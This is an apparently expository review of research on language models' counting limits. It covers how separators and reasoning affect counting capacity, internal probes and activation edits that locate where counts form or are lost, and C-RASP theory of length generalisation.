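Some changes of symbol had little effect. Claude Sonnet 5 counted a, b, x, "aa" and two Greek letters to between 84 and 89. Occasionally the effect was large, and Llama 4 Maverick counted to 55 with "a" but only to 5 with "aa". Separating the symbols with a space instead of a comma lowered the capacity of 15 of the 16 models, in some cases only slightly. When the separator was a section sign (§), Claude Sonnet 5 counted a's only to 19.

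The number of tokens in the row does not explain these differences, since tokens per item accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation within models across the 176 scans. In one model, separating items with a section sign instead of a comma added about a tenth of a token per item but cut the capacity by three quarters. The position of the last item should have been about as useful with either separator, so a simple position shortcut doesn't explain the drop, and neither does a general rule for counting items.

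Even so, models that count far with one kind of row tend to count far with the others. On a logarithmic scale, differences between models accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in capacity (95 per cent interval 50 to 88), and the kind of row accounted for 6 per cent. The remaining 18 per cent was a mix of measurement noise and effects specific to particular models and rows.

The 77 per cent figure is high partly because the models differ so much, with median capacities from 12 to 295, so it does not mean that a model's counting is mostly independent of the symbols. Among six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, capacities were within a factor of three of one another. In that group, differences between models explained 39 per cent of the variance and the kind of row explained 30 per cent. Changes within a single model are better evidence of whether a procedure carries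 over to new symbols, and they range from almost none to an elevenfold drop.

Distractors also made counting less accurate. When Dai and Fan mixed other items into the row, the six open-weight models, answering immediately, gave the right count in only 10 to 48 per cent of cases, even though the correct counts were far below the limits the same models reached with identical items. Gemini 3.7 Flash handled a similar change much better, counting up to 326 occurrences of a chosen digit scattered among other digits, close to its capacity of 352 for identical items. Unlike the open-weight models in this test, it could reason first, and its rows contained different items that could serve as landmarks.

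### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models let the user switch reasoning on or off. Dai and Fan compared the two settings in 77 models where they could confirm that the switch worked. The median change in capacity was zero, though the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on.

Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. DeepSeek V3.2 went from 12 items to at least 80 when Dai and Fan allowed it 32,768 tokens of output. Google's Gemma 4 26B fell from 83 to about 40, and it still ran out of tokens on rows of 41 items under the larger limit. Sixteen models had reached the original output limit with reasoning on. Quadrupling the limit for them would raise the median change across all 77 models only from zero to one item, although ten of the sixteen still had no settled capacity.

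The reasoning texts partly explain why extra tokens help so little. Dai and Fan examined 697 texts that led to wrong answers. In 434, the final number did not follow from the visible reasoning. In 247, the model wrote its own copy of the row or a numbered list and counted that instead, and the list often ran too long or stopped at a round total. One model listed numbers up to 1,000, then wrote that this had been a simulation and that it still had to count the actual row.

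Correct answers also did not always follow from the written reasoning. One model with a capacity of 132 gave the correct total for a row of 198, although it had stopped counting at 93 and settled on 198 without finishing. Dai and Fan caution that visible reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, and some companies show only a summary of that reasoning.

Claude Sonnet 5, which has a counting capacity of 89, could follow a chain of 299 links from word to word and keep a running total through 320 changes, so the number of steps alone does not cause the difficulty. In those tasks, the model can refer back to a particular link or change when it writes down an intermediate result.

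### Telling a model to count

In *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models* (2025), Hou, Zorzi and Testolin tested whether five models count without being told to. They used two tasks that psychologists use with children. In the naming task, the model gives the number of letters or words in a list. In the production task, it writes a letter or word a given number of times. The totals ran from 10 to 100 in steps of ten.

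The instructions came in four versions. One told the model to count and to use numbers or other marks to keep track. Another gave no advice, a third allowed it to count only "in your mind", and the last prohibited counting. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the correct total, with both tasks combined.

| Model | Told to count | No advice | Counting "in your mind" | Counting prohibited |
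|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 69 | 103 | 132 |
| QwQ-32B | 138 | 171 | 90 | 79 |

When told to count, most models produced lists almost perfectly. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no mistakes in any valid production trial, Llama made one and GPT-4.1 made three. The models typically numbered each item as they wrote it ("1. Q", "2. Q"), which gave every item its own landmark. Dai and Fan's rows lack these landmarks. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, made 57 mistakes because it counted properly in its reasoning but miscopied the list into its answer.

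Naming was harder, even with the instruction to count. GPT-4.1 sometimes copied the list with the wrong number of items and then counted its copy correctly. In one case it copied a list of "storm" correctly and split its count into six lines of ten, but then said there were seven lines and answered 70. These mistakes resemble those in Dai and Fan's reasoning texts.

Hou and colleagues conclude that no model counts spontaneously. Without advice, only one production trial, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed systematic counting. But they looked for counting only in the production task, and they could have missed any that GPT-5 or Gemini did in hidden reasoning. Their results do show that some models can carry out a counting procedure accurately but often don't use it unless asked, so a wrong answer to "how many?" is poor evidence that those models lack the procedure.

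The two studies' results for GPT-5 also seem to conflict. It counted comma-separated a's up to 101 in Dai and Fan's test, but its counts were off by an average of 5 per cent in the Padova study, where no total exceeded 100. The Padova lists had no commas, and the prompt told the model that it was taking part in a psychological experiment. It is unclear which of these differences matters, but a counting limit measured with one prompt and format evidently doesn't guarantee exact counts below that limit with another.

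### Copying the row into a tool

A model could easily get round these limits by writing a program that counts. Hou and colleagues asked GPT-5 for such a program 30 times, without specifying whether it should count letters or words. Eleven could handle either, and ten of those always gave the right answer. The others generally required the kind of item to be specified, a limitation due as much to the request as to the programs.

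The program also needs the right input. Dai and Fan told two models to copy the row exactly into a tool call, with no counting required. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied rows of up to 420 items correctly, and Claude Sonnet 5 copied rows of up to 448. Beyond that, Gemini left out 50 to 200 items at a time, while Claude sometimes added as many as 475. Even a correct program would then return the wrong count. Letting the program read the original text directly avoids this problem.

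*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found a similar weakness in other copying tasks. All the models it tested became less accurate as inputs grew longer, and they did especially badly on strings of zeros and ones with many repeated stretches. But difficulty with copying cannot fully explain the counting limit, because Claude Sonnet 5 could copy rows five times as long as those it could count.

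### Counting a list and finding a place in it

Models count reliably below their limits, so researchers can test whether they can use the same knowledge for another task. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 5, 10 or 20 letters or words. They asked how many items there were, which item was at a given position and where a given item was. Each prompt began with three worked examples to show what the question meant.

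Counting was nearly perfect for all but the smallest models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 got 78 per cent right with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), 96 per cent with 4 billion and 100 per cent with 9 billion. Accuracy at finding an item by its position from the start of a list of twenty also rose with size, from 23 per cent for the smallest of the three to 84 per cent for the largest. When the position was given from the end, accuracy rose only from 6 to 16 per cent.

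Much stronger models made the same kind of mistake. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified the second-to-last of four letters 27 per cent of the time, although it can count a row of more than 600 a's. The four-year-olds with the row of ducks, mentioned earlier, had a similar gap in ability.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that each item carries information about its place from the start of the list. The last item's place gives the total, so counting requires no further work, but finding an item by its place from the end requires the model to subtract one position from another. They point out that rotary encoding, common in current models, makes this subtraction difficult because it leaves positions out of the values that attention averages. Chang and Bisk's rotary networks had the same problem when counting modulo ten. The explanation is still speculative for large models, since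 Zhang and colleagues didn't look inside them.

Reasoning improved accuracy on the position tasks, at least for larger models. With up to 256 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3.6 35B's average score rose from 63 to 94 per cent, while the two smallest Qwen models did no better or slightly worse.

Further training also helped, and the improvement partly carried over to a new format. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 4B on about 70,000 examples of finding items by position, changing only a small set of added parameters. They then tested it on short Python expressions that pick items out of a list. Its score rose from 32 to 71 per cent, and from 17 to 71 per cent on indexing from the end. On nested expressions, where one item gives the position of another, it reached only 44 per cent.

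### What else counting capacity goes with

Dai and Fan propose that counting measures a broader ability, which they call task modelling. A model with this ability keeps a running summary that every step contributes to, though no single place in the text records it. Long tasks might depend on such a summary. If so, counting capacity should correlate with performance on some tasks that involve no counting.

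Counting capacity correlated only weakly with scores on several well-known tests. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and 0 if there is no relation, was 0.24 with the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam and 0.31 with the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It was 0.60 with the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, but general capability accounts for that relation. Capacity correlated more strongly with total parameter count, at 0.69 over the 103 models whose size is public.

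The strongest correlations were with Balrog, which tests models on games (0.87), WeirdML, which gives them unusual machine-learning problems (0.80), and the time horizon estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models (0.78). The horizon is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Dai and Fan then controlled for general capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than fifty benchmarks. This reduced the correlations with Balrog and WeirdML to 0.07 and 0.30. Over the 24 models with both a METR horizon and an Epoch score, the correlation with the horizon fell only from 0.83 to 0.74 (95 per cent interval 0.39 to 0.87).

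They found the link with METR's horizon by screening 66 benchmarks, and with so many comparisons some high correlations will occur by chance. The *p*-value was still below 0.004 after a correction for all 66, so chance is unlikely to explain the link. However, that calculation treats the models as independent, and 17 of the 24 come from OpenAI or Anthropic. It is also unclear whether capacity improves predictions of the horizon. Adding it to the Epoch index increased the explained share of variance by an estimated 0.06, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.30.

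Another test, of object tracking, has the model read where four objects are, follow a list of swaps and say where one of them ended up. With reasoning off, the number of swaps a model could follow correlated with its counting capacity at 0.66 across 22 models. Most of this correlation came from differences between companies, as it fell to 0.31 without Anthropic's five models. Reasoning raised tracking capacity in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6, but hardly changed their counting.

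Dai and Fan also gave 29 models six tasks with rows or grids of digits, such as applying a recolouring rule and then counting the cells with a certain digit. On average, performance rose in proportion to counting capacity, but individual models were often far from the trend. GPT-5.4's median result was 6 per cent of the predicted level, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was three times the predicted level.

The grids imitate ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. Models trained before its release scored poorly whatever their counting capacity. The 29 trained afterwards scored higher, and their scores tended to rise with capacity, though general capability explains much of that relation. Three of these later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, scored better on ARC-AGI-2 than expected from their capacities, yet failed one of Dai and Fan's similar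 tasks with only four items. Dai and Fan suspect that these models had become familiar with the benchmark's format, but have not tested this by changing the format while keeping the task the same.

Correlations cannot show that counting and longer tasks draw on one ability. A more direct test is to give a model a second task while it counts. In May, Dai and Fan reported that reasoning and coding questions made GPT-5.4 mini count less accurately, and concluded that the tasks competed for the same internal resource. Their newer experiments gave less clear results. Claude Sonnet 5 lost a third of its counting capacity when it also had to follow a chain of links, and this happened in all five scans. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 19 per cent with a grid task, but it also lost 9 per cent when an equally long text was simply added, and the difference between the two losses could be due to chance. Applying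 a rule to a row of digits seemed to cause large losses in single scans of both models, but the effect disappeared when Dai and Fan repeated the test five times.

The evidence for task modelling as a distinct ability is therefore thin. Dai and Fan say they haven't shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long tasks. Counting identical items is also artificial, and models working on long tasks can usually keep notes. Dai and Fan suggest that a model may still have to take in all its notes in a single pass at each step, which would limit how many it can use. They propose to test this by varying the length of the notes.

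METR's time horizon and counting capacity can be only loosely connected. From Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose from 100 to 719 minutes while counting capacity stayed near 600. The later Opus models, whose capacities dropped below 200, would test the link better, but they had no METR scores when Dai and Fan made the comparison.

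## How a count is formed inside a model, and where it is lost

A model may miscount because it never forms a correct total, or because it forms one and fails to turn it into a numeral. The lengths at which models fail do not show which of these happened. To find out, researchers have worked out what attention can compute, and have read and altered the vectors inside trained models.

### Turning an average into a count

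Take a row of *n* tokens that opens with a start marker and contains *k* a's among other letters. Suppose that one entry of the value vector is 1 for every a and 0 for everything else, and that another entry is 1 only for the start marker. If the last token attends equally to all *n* tokens, attention returns the averages

$$\frac{k}{n} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{n}.$$

The fraction *k*/*n* alone is only a proportion, the same for three a's in ten tokens as for thirty in a hundred. The start marker supplies the missing length, and later layers can recover the count by division:

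$$k = \frac{k/n}{1/n}$$

With twenty a's in a row of 41 tokens, the averages are about 0.488 and 0.0244, and their quotient is 20. If the row contains only a's after the marker, *k* is *n* − 1 and the network needs only 1/*n*. But neighbouring values of 1/*n* quickly become hard to tell apart:

| *n* | 1/*n* | 1/(*n* + 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0909 | 0.0091 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | about 0.0001 |
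| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000999 | about 0.000001 |

Many models store these numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. It rounds 1/190 and 1/191 to the same number, so a network that held the count only as 1/*n* would start to confuse neighbouring totals at around 190. This would happen at much smaller counts if the network added 1/*n* to an entry already close to 1, where adjacent bfloat16 values are about 0.008 apart. The network could then barely distinguish ten from eleven, and could not distinguish fifty from fifty-one.

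This limit is not absolute, because a token's vector has many entries, often thousands, and a network can spread the count over them. Ten entries that each take only four distinguishable values can represent more than a million different totals. Chang and Bisk's modular counters did something similar by grouping positions by last digit, which is no harder to read in a long row than in a short one. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that transformers can express complicated relations between counts, such as whether the number of a's times the number of b's exceeds the square of the number of c's. Such proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

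### Limits in theory

*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) studies how large a network must be to count how often the last token of a sequence occurs in that sequence. If token vectors have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens, each token can have its own entry. Attention then produces a histogram of the sequence, and the network reads off the last token's count. With a larger vocabulary, the token vectors overlap and the counts interfere with one another.

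Another method works with fewer entries. The last token attends only to tokens identical to itself, so each of *c* matches gets a weight of 1/*c*. An MLP, the small network that processes each token after attention, then turns 1/*c* back into *c*. According to Yehudai and colleagues, the MLP's width must grow in proportion to the length of the row, so a network of fixed size can count this way only up to a limited length. This result does not carry over directly to language models, because the networks they studied output the count as a single number, while a language model chooses among numerals.

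They also prove a limit for networks of any depth. For rows that consist of *N* copies of one token and then a final token, the error on at least one row is no smaller than

$$\frac{N}{2} - \frac{(H K_1 K_2)^L R}{m^{1/d} - 1}$$

Here *m* is the vocabulary size, *d* the number of entries per vector, *L* the number of layers and *H* the number of attention operations that run in parallel in each layer. *R* limits the length of the token vectors, and $K_1$ and $K_2$ limit how much attention and the MLPs can amplify differences. The proof takes the two tokens with the most similar vectors. Swapping one for the other changes the correct answer by about *N*, but the limits on amplification also limit how much the network's answer can change.

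The bound matters only for rows that are very long compared with the amplification, so it cannot explain why a large model fails at fifty items. For a model with 32 layers, a vocabulary of 100,000, vectors of 4,096 entries and length at most 1, and an amplification of 2 per layer, it puts no limit on rows shorter than about three trillion tokens.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, found a limit that can take effect much sooner. They compared a row with the same row plus one more copy of its last token. The longer the row, the less the extra copy changes the average, and the network's final vectors for the two rows become arbitrarily close. Once the difference is smaller than the computer's precision, the network must give both rows the same answer, so at least one count is wrong. The proof assumes that all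 vectors are bounded and that the effect of position fades to nothing with distance. It does not give a length at which the vectors become indistinguishable.

In Google's Gemma 7B, the difference between the vectors was close to machine precision at about fifty repeated digits. Varying the digits delayed the collapse, and in a copying test a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. The rows that Dai and Fan used have commas between the items, so the theorem does not cover them directly. The six open-weight models they tested also counted less accurately in rows of mixed items, so repetition alone cannot explain their limits.

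### Reading a count and changing it

To look for a count inside a trained model, researchers often fit a linear readout, also called a linear probe. They record the vector *h* at one layer for many rows and choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

$$\hat{n} = w \cdot h + b$$

comes as close as possible to the true count. They then test it on counts that they left out of the fitting. Without that test a good fit means little, because a vector with thousands of entries can fit a few dozen rows perfectly by chance.

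A successful readout shows that information about the count is present in a simple form, but not that the network uses it. When the items are identical, the readout may be measuring the length of the row or the position of the last item instead, since both increase with the count.

An activation edit tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change a vector while the network runs and check whether the answer changes. They may shift the vector in the readout's direction, set the output of one component to zero, or replace the vector with one from another row. Because any large disturbance can alter an answer, they compare the result with that of an equally large edit in a random direction.

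### Six models on both sides of their limits

Dai and Fan used both methods in six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, at four depths from about a quarter of the way through the network to the last layer. Counts up to each model's counting capacity were readable at every depth. In early layers, the rounded readout matched the true count in 69 to 96 per cent of rows. By the last layer, this share had fallen by 20 to 50 percentage points.

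Just past the capacity, the readout from the earliest of these layers still rose with each extra item, but in five of the models it rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 instead of 1, and in the sixth by 0.06. In all six, the readout from the last layer fell as the row grew. The rounded readout matched the true count in at most 11 per cent of these rows at any depth, which was worse than the models' own answers. The early layers therefore seem to encode the rough size of a row beyond the capacity, but not an exact total. Since Dai and Fan fitted the readouts on shorter rows, the networks might also encode larger totals in a form that these readouts miss.

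Shifting the final token's vector along the direction in which the count is easiest to read almost never changed the answer. But when the whole vector in the last layer was replaced with one from another row, the model produced the first token of that row's answer. The models therefore do not take their answers from the direction in which the count is easiest to read.

Editing the vectors at the item positions had more effect. Partway through the network, Dai and Fan shifted these vectors as if each item had a higher or lower running count. For each unit of shift, the answer moved by 0.52 in Google's Gemma 4 26B, and by up to 0.43 and 0.20 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. In the other three models it hardly moved, possibly because the edits missed the layers that matter. Past the capacity, the answer moved by at most 0.1 in any model.

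They also tested whether the network continues from a count carried by earlier items. Suppose one row has 20 a's and a donor row has 30. They would replace the vectors of the last eight to twelve items in the shorter row with the donor's, without changing the text, and then add five more a's. A network that recounts the text should answer 25, while one that continues from the transplanted vectors should answer 35. The answer was exactly the donor's count plus the added items in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Putting a row's own vectors back did not change the answer.

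This is good evidence that these three models can add new items to a carried count, as a counting rule would. But the transplant was more exact when the items in the two rows were at similar positions in the prompt, so the items may partly carry a position instead of an abstract total. In gpt-oss-20b, transplanting only the last four items had no effect, so the count does not pass from one item to the next through a single vector.

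Dai and Fan applied the same edit to Gemma while it tracked objects through a list of swaps. Gemma's answers matched the donor's locations in 28 to 59 per cent of questions, compared with 13 to 39 per cent when they put the original vectors back. With reasoning on, the model reread the list and gave the correct location in 38 of 39 cases. It could do this because the written swaps fully determine where each object is.

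In a row of mixed items, the number of items of one kind differs from the length of the row. Dai and Fan could read this count and the length along nearly perpendicular directions, so the models represent how many items of a chosen kind have appeared. But the readout fitted on rows of identical items did not work on mixed rows. Either the models store the count differently in the two kinds of row, or the original readout had partly measured length. A new readout came within one of the true count in 43 to 86 per cent of mixed rows, but was exactly right in only 19 to 29 per cent.

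### Late layers that favour a wrong answer

Other studies trace the failure to layers near the output. Venkatesh asked five small models to count repeated words separated by spaces. Given "apple" ten times, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. Readouts recovered the count almost perfectly in these models, though Venkatesh fitted the readouts on only 13 rows of three to fifteen words, in which the count equalled the length.

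Venkatesh used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to earlier layers, to find where the wrong answer arose. In all three models, an MLP 85 to 93 per cent of the way through the network determined the wrong number the model gave. Venkatesh concludes that this MLP overwrites a correct count.

The evidence for overwriting is mixed. In the 1B model, the leading number just before that MLP was 12 for every row tested from eight to fifteen words, so it was correct only for twelve. Switching the MLP off changed some answers but corrected none. In the 3B model, replacing the MLP's output with its average from lists of different words gave the right answer for eight, nine and eleven words, but 11 for ten words and 13 for twelve.

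The fault also depended on which item was repeated and how the copies were separated. The 1B model correctly counted ten 1s or ten 0s but answered 8 for ten copies of "apple", "cat" or "the". The 3B model counted ten copies of "apple" correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern when models of 2 to 9 billion parameters counted letters in words. The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than guessing. In Qwen2.5 3B, a readout gave the correct count more than 80 per cent of the time at the end of the word, but less often at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. The last two layers then shifted probability from the right answer to a wrong one. Letter counting may work differently from counting a row, because a network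 could learn the number of p's in "apple" as a fact about the word and recall it without counting.

Bai and Mehrotra link the late layers to a change in how models store large counts. In two models of about 30 billion parameters, the average vectors for neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring small counts. The gaps between values of 1/*n* shrink in a similar way, although the models may not use 1/*n* to represent counts. Suppressing parts of the late MLPs improved accuracy on large counts by up to 20 per cent without reducing it on small ones. *The Unembedding Bottleneck* reports a similar result for single-digit counts. It also attributes the failure to the geometry of the vectors, since the count stayed readable up to the final layer.

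The same remedy does not work equally well in every model. According to *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Qwen and Gemma models both do much worse on lists with an odd number of items. Removing or partly reversing the output of a late MLP fixed 20 per cent of these failures in Qwen 32B and 25 per cent in Qwen 14B, but only about 5 per cent in Gemma 27B. Making the models enumerate the items eliminated the gap between odd- and even-length lists in both Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B.

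### A running count that depends on separators

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, looked for a running count inside models reading lists of one to nine fruits. They moved the vectors of a few items and their separators from one list to another, and predicted the total a model would give if it continued from the transplanted count. When they moved three items and the question came before the list, Qwen2.5 gave the predicted total an average probability of 1.00 and Llama 3 gave it 0.86. When the question came after the list, these probabilities fell to 0.23 and 0.12. Yet both models counted repeated fruits equally well whether the question came first or last, so they may reach the total in another way when it comes last.

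Changing the separators greatly affected the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for lists of one repeated fruit, with the question after the list.

| Separators | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commas | 92 | 94 |
| Some commas replaced with other marks | 8 | 17 |
| Some commas removed | 56 | 8 |
| Some commas repeated | 8 | 56 |
| No separators | 97 | 19 |

A rule for counting fruit would not be affected by an extra comma, so these errors suggest that the models partly count separators or rely on a regular pattern. This could also help explain why a new separator changed capacity so much in the tests of deployed models.

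The internal count carried over to other items. Hasani and colleagues measured how the vectors changed from one position to another in lists of fruits, then applied those changes to lists of animals. The answers shifted as predicted 68 per cent of the time on average.

The model's answer also often matched the highest running count anywhere in an edited list. In an ordinary list the highest running count is also the last, so choosing the highest is a shortcut that works on ordinary lists but can fail on edited ones.

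### Counting characters to break a line

A model can also use a count without stating it as a numeral. In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. According to *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), Aktagon's summary of the study, the model represents the number of characters in the current line as a position along a curve in its vector space. It estimates the line width and compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. A curve that bends through several dimensions can be much longer than a straight line in the same space, which leaves more room between neighbouring counts.

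T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* extended the analysis to other models. Several modern families predicted line breaks reliably, while GPT-2 did badly even in its larger versions. In the models that succeed, the count does reach the line-break prediction. Models probably get much more practice from ordinary text at breaking lines than at saying how many a's are in a row. Success at familiar line widths does not show that the same curve would extend to much longer lines.

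### Whether a readable count is a general one

Nearly all of these studies found some trace of the count in models that answered wrongly. They differ on why the trace does not lead to a correct answer, and therefore on how close the models are to a general counting rule.

If a late layer overwrites a correct count, switching off that layer should restore the right answer. So far, such edits have corrected only a minority of failures in the Qwen models and very few in Gemma.

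If the internal states for large totals are close together, the model represents quantity less precisely as the total grows. This falls short of inductive counting, because adding one more item no longer produces a state that the network can reliably distinguish from the previous one.

If the model's representations of the items contain a usable total but later layers cannot turn it into a numeral, the model would have much of the counting rule but lack the link between totals and number names. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* reports a similar gap with images of artificial Go boards. Well beyond the training range, quantities could still be read from the models' internal representations, although the models could no longer count the stones.

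More than one of these faults may occur in the same model. Most of the evidence that models form a correct count in text but fail to output it comes from small totals: up to three for Datta and colleagues, nine for Hasani and colleagues and fifteen for Venkatesh. Dai and Fan tested totals in the tens and above, both below and above their models' limits. Below the limit, they found a count that three models could carry forward, but above it they found only a rough estimate at every depth they tested. This suggests a procedure with a limited range more than a general count that the models fail to output.

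## Which tasks should carry over to longer inputs: theory and tests

A theory could predict, before anyone trains a network, which tasks it will extend to longer inputs. In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers tend to extend to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that a short RASP-L program can solve. RASP-L is a small programming language whose commands mimic the operations of a transformer and limit how a program can use positions.

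*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that experiments supported the conjecture but identifies two gaps. Nobody had proved that models generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a RASP-L program, and RASP-L was not completely defined, so it was hard to prove that a task has no such program. The paper therefore uses C-RASP, a related language with an exact definition.

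### Two programs that work at any length

A C-RASP program gives every position in a row some true-or-false values and some counts. Its central command moves information between positions:

$$C(i) = \#\{\,j \le i : B(j)\,\}$$

For each position *i*, one command counts the positions up to *i* where the statement *B* holds. The other commands work at one position at a time. They check which symbol is there, combine statements with "and" and "not", add or subtract counts, choose between two counts, or test whether one count is at most another. The program gives its answer at the last position, and it has the same number of commands however long the input is.

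A transformer that attends equally to all tokens so far gets the fraction *C*(*i*)/*i* instead of the count *C*(*i*). That is enough to compare two counts, because both fractions have the same denominator.

The majority task asks whether a row has more a's than b's. Its program needs three lines:

1. *A*(*i*) = the number of a's up to *i*
2. *B*(*i*) = the number of b's up to *i*
3. Answer: *A*(*i*) > *B*(*i*)

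For the row "a b b a a", the program gives the right answer at the fifth position:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | a | b | b | a | a |
| *A* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *B* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *A* > *B* | yes | no | no | no | yes |

The next program checks whether a row of round brackets is balanced, meaning that every closing bracket pairs with an earlier opening bracket and no bracket is left open. Equal numbers of opening and closing brackets are not enough, because ")(" has one of each but is not balanced.

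1. *L*(*i*) = the number of opening brackets up to *i*
2. *R*(*i*) = the number of closing brackets up to *i*
3. *Bad*(*i*): *R*(*i*) > *L*(*i*)
4. *V*(*i*) = the number of positions up to *i* where *Bad* holds
5. Answer: *L*(*i*) = *R*(*i*) and *V*(*i*) = 0

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| *L* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *R* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *Bad* | no | no | yes | no |
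| *V* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The totals are equal at the end, but *V* is 1, so the program rejects the row. For "(())", *V* stays at 0 and the program accepts. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar program for brackets nested at most four deep. That program also requires that *L* − *R* never exceeds four.

### Why prefix counts do not give parity

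Parity is the task of deciding whether the number of a's in a row of letters is odd. A machine that reads one letter at a time needs only two states, "odd" and "even". A C-RASP program can count the a's but cannot tell whether the count is odd, because it has no command that takes a remainder and its other commands cannot be combined to do the same thing.

We can see why by running any program without position tests on a row of only a's. The number of a's up to position *i* is *i*, and the number of b's is 0. Adding and subtracting such counts gives straight lines, like 2*i* − 3. The result of comparing two straight lines stops changing once *i* is large enough. Once a statement's truth value stops changing, the count of positions where it holds also follows a straight line. The same reasoning applies to each command in turn, so every true-or-false value in the program eventually stops changing.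 The program therefore can't compute parity, because the correct answer changes with every added a.

Information about position can make this special case solvable. Huang and colleagues add two kinds of position test to C-RASP. A periodic test can check, for example, whether a position is odd or even, and a local test can check whether two positions are a certain short distance apart. In a string containing only a's, the position equals the count, so a periodic test gives the parity. Chang and Bisk's networks seem to have counted modulo ten in much the same way.

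When b's are mixed in, the position no longer gives the count, and Huang and colleagues prove that even the extended language has no program for parity. Chang and Bisk's networks did extend counting modulo four in rows of mixed letters. But no letter appeared more than ten times in those rows, so a program could compare the count with ten fixed values.

### The length generalisation theorem

Huang and colleagues prove that tasks with a C-RASP program extend under an idealised form of training:

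1. Choose a length *n* and consider all transformers with room for *n* positions.
2. Keep only those that give the right output on every input of length up to *n*/2.
3. From these, choose one whose complexity score is within 1/*n* of the lowest possible.
4. Repeat this for larger and larger *n*.

If the task has a program, then for every length *n* above some threshold $N_0$, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length *n*, even though it only had to fit inputs up to length *n*/2.

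The complexity score, or regulariser, adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also includes the term

$$\sum_{l,h,j} \left| p_1^T K_{l,h}^T Q_{l,h}\, p_j \right|^2$$

where $p_j$ is the code for position *j*, and $K_{l,h}$ and $Q_{l,h}$ produce the keys and queries of head *h* in layer *l*. This term is large if tokens attend to each other merely because of their positions. Attention between positions far apart might do no harm on short training inputs, where such pairs never occur, but could spoil the answer on long ones.

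The proof works by elimination. A program corresponds to a solution whose complexity stays below a fixed limit at every length, so the chosen transformers stay below a limit too. Only finitely many procedures have complexity below that limit. Each wrong one fails on some input, and step 2 removes it once *n*/2 reaches the length of that input, so only correct procedures remain once *n* is large enough.

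Real training differs from this because it uses a sample of inputs instead of all of them. It also adjusts weights gradually, so it may settle on a solution that is not the simplest. It doesn't minimise this score, although Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights tend to keep the position term small in wide networks. The theorem gives no value for $N_0$, so we can't use it to tell whether training on rows of fifty is enough. It covers networks with absolute positional encodings or no positional encoding, but not the rotary encoding common in current models.

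The theorem does not rule out that tasks without a program sometimes extend from *n*/2 to *n*, but Huang and colleagues show that many such tasks need solutions that become more complex as inputs grow. Suppose one person holds the first half of a row of 2*N* symbols and another holds the second half. If the task has a program, the first person needs to send only a fixed multiple of log *N* bits, because a few counts summarise that half. A count of up to 1,000 takes ten bits, whereas copying an arbitrary string of 1,000 bits requires sending all 1,000. Copying therefore has no program, and neither does adding long numbers. Copying a string without repeated symbols does have one, because each symbol identifies the one after it.

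The theorem does not guarantee inductive counting either, even though C-RASP has counting built in. The theorem assumes a fixed set of output symbols. To output the numeral for a total, a program must compare its count with a separate constant for each numeral, so a program of fixed size can handle only a limited number of totals. A program exists for Chang and Bisk's 100 numerals, but training rows of up to fifty do not show which numerals go with larger totals.

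### How long the training inputs must be

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length for C-RASP in general from an upper limit on the size of the right program. This is true even if the programs use only two levels of counting, as the bracket program does.

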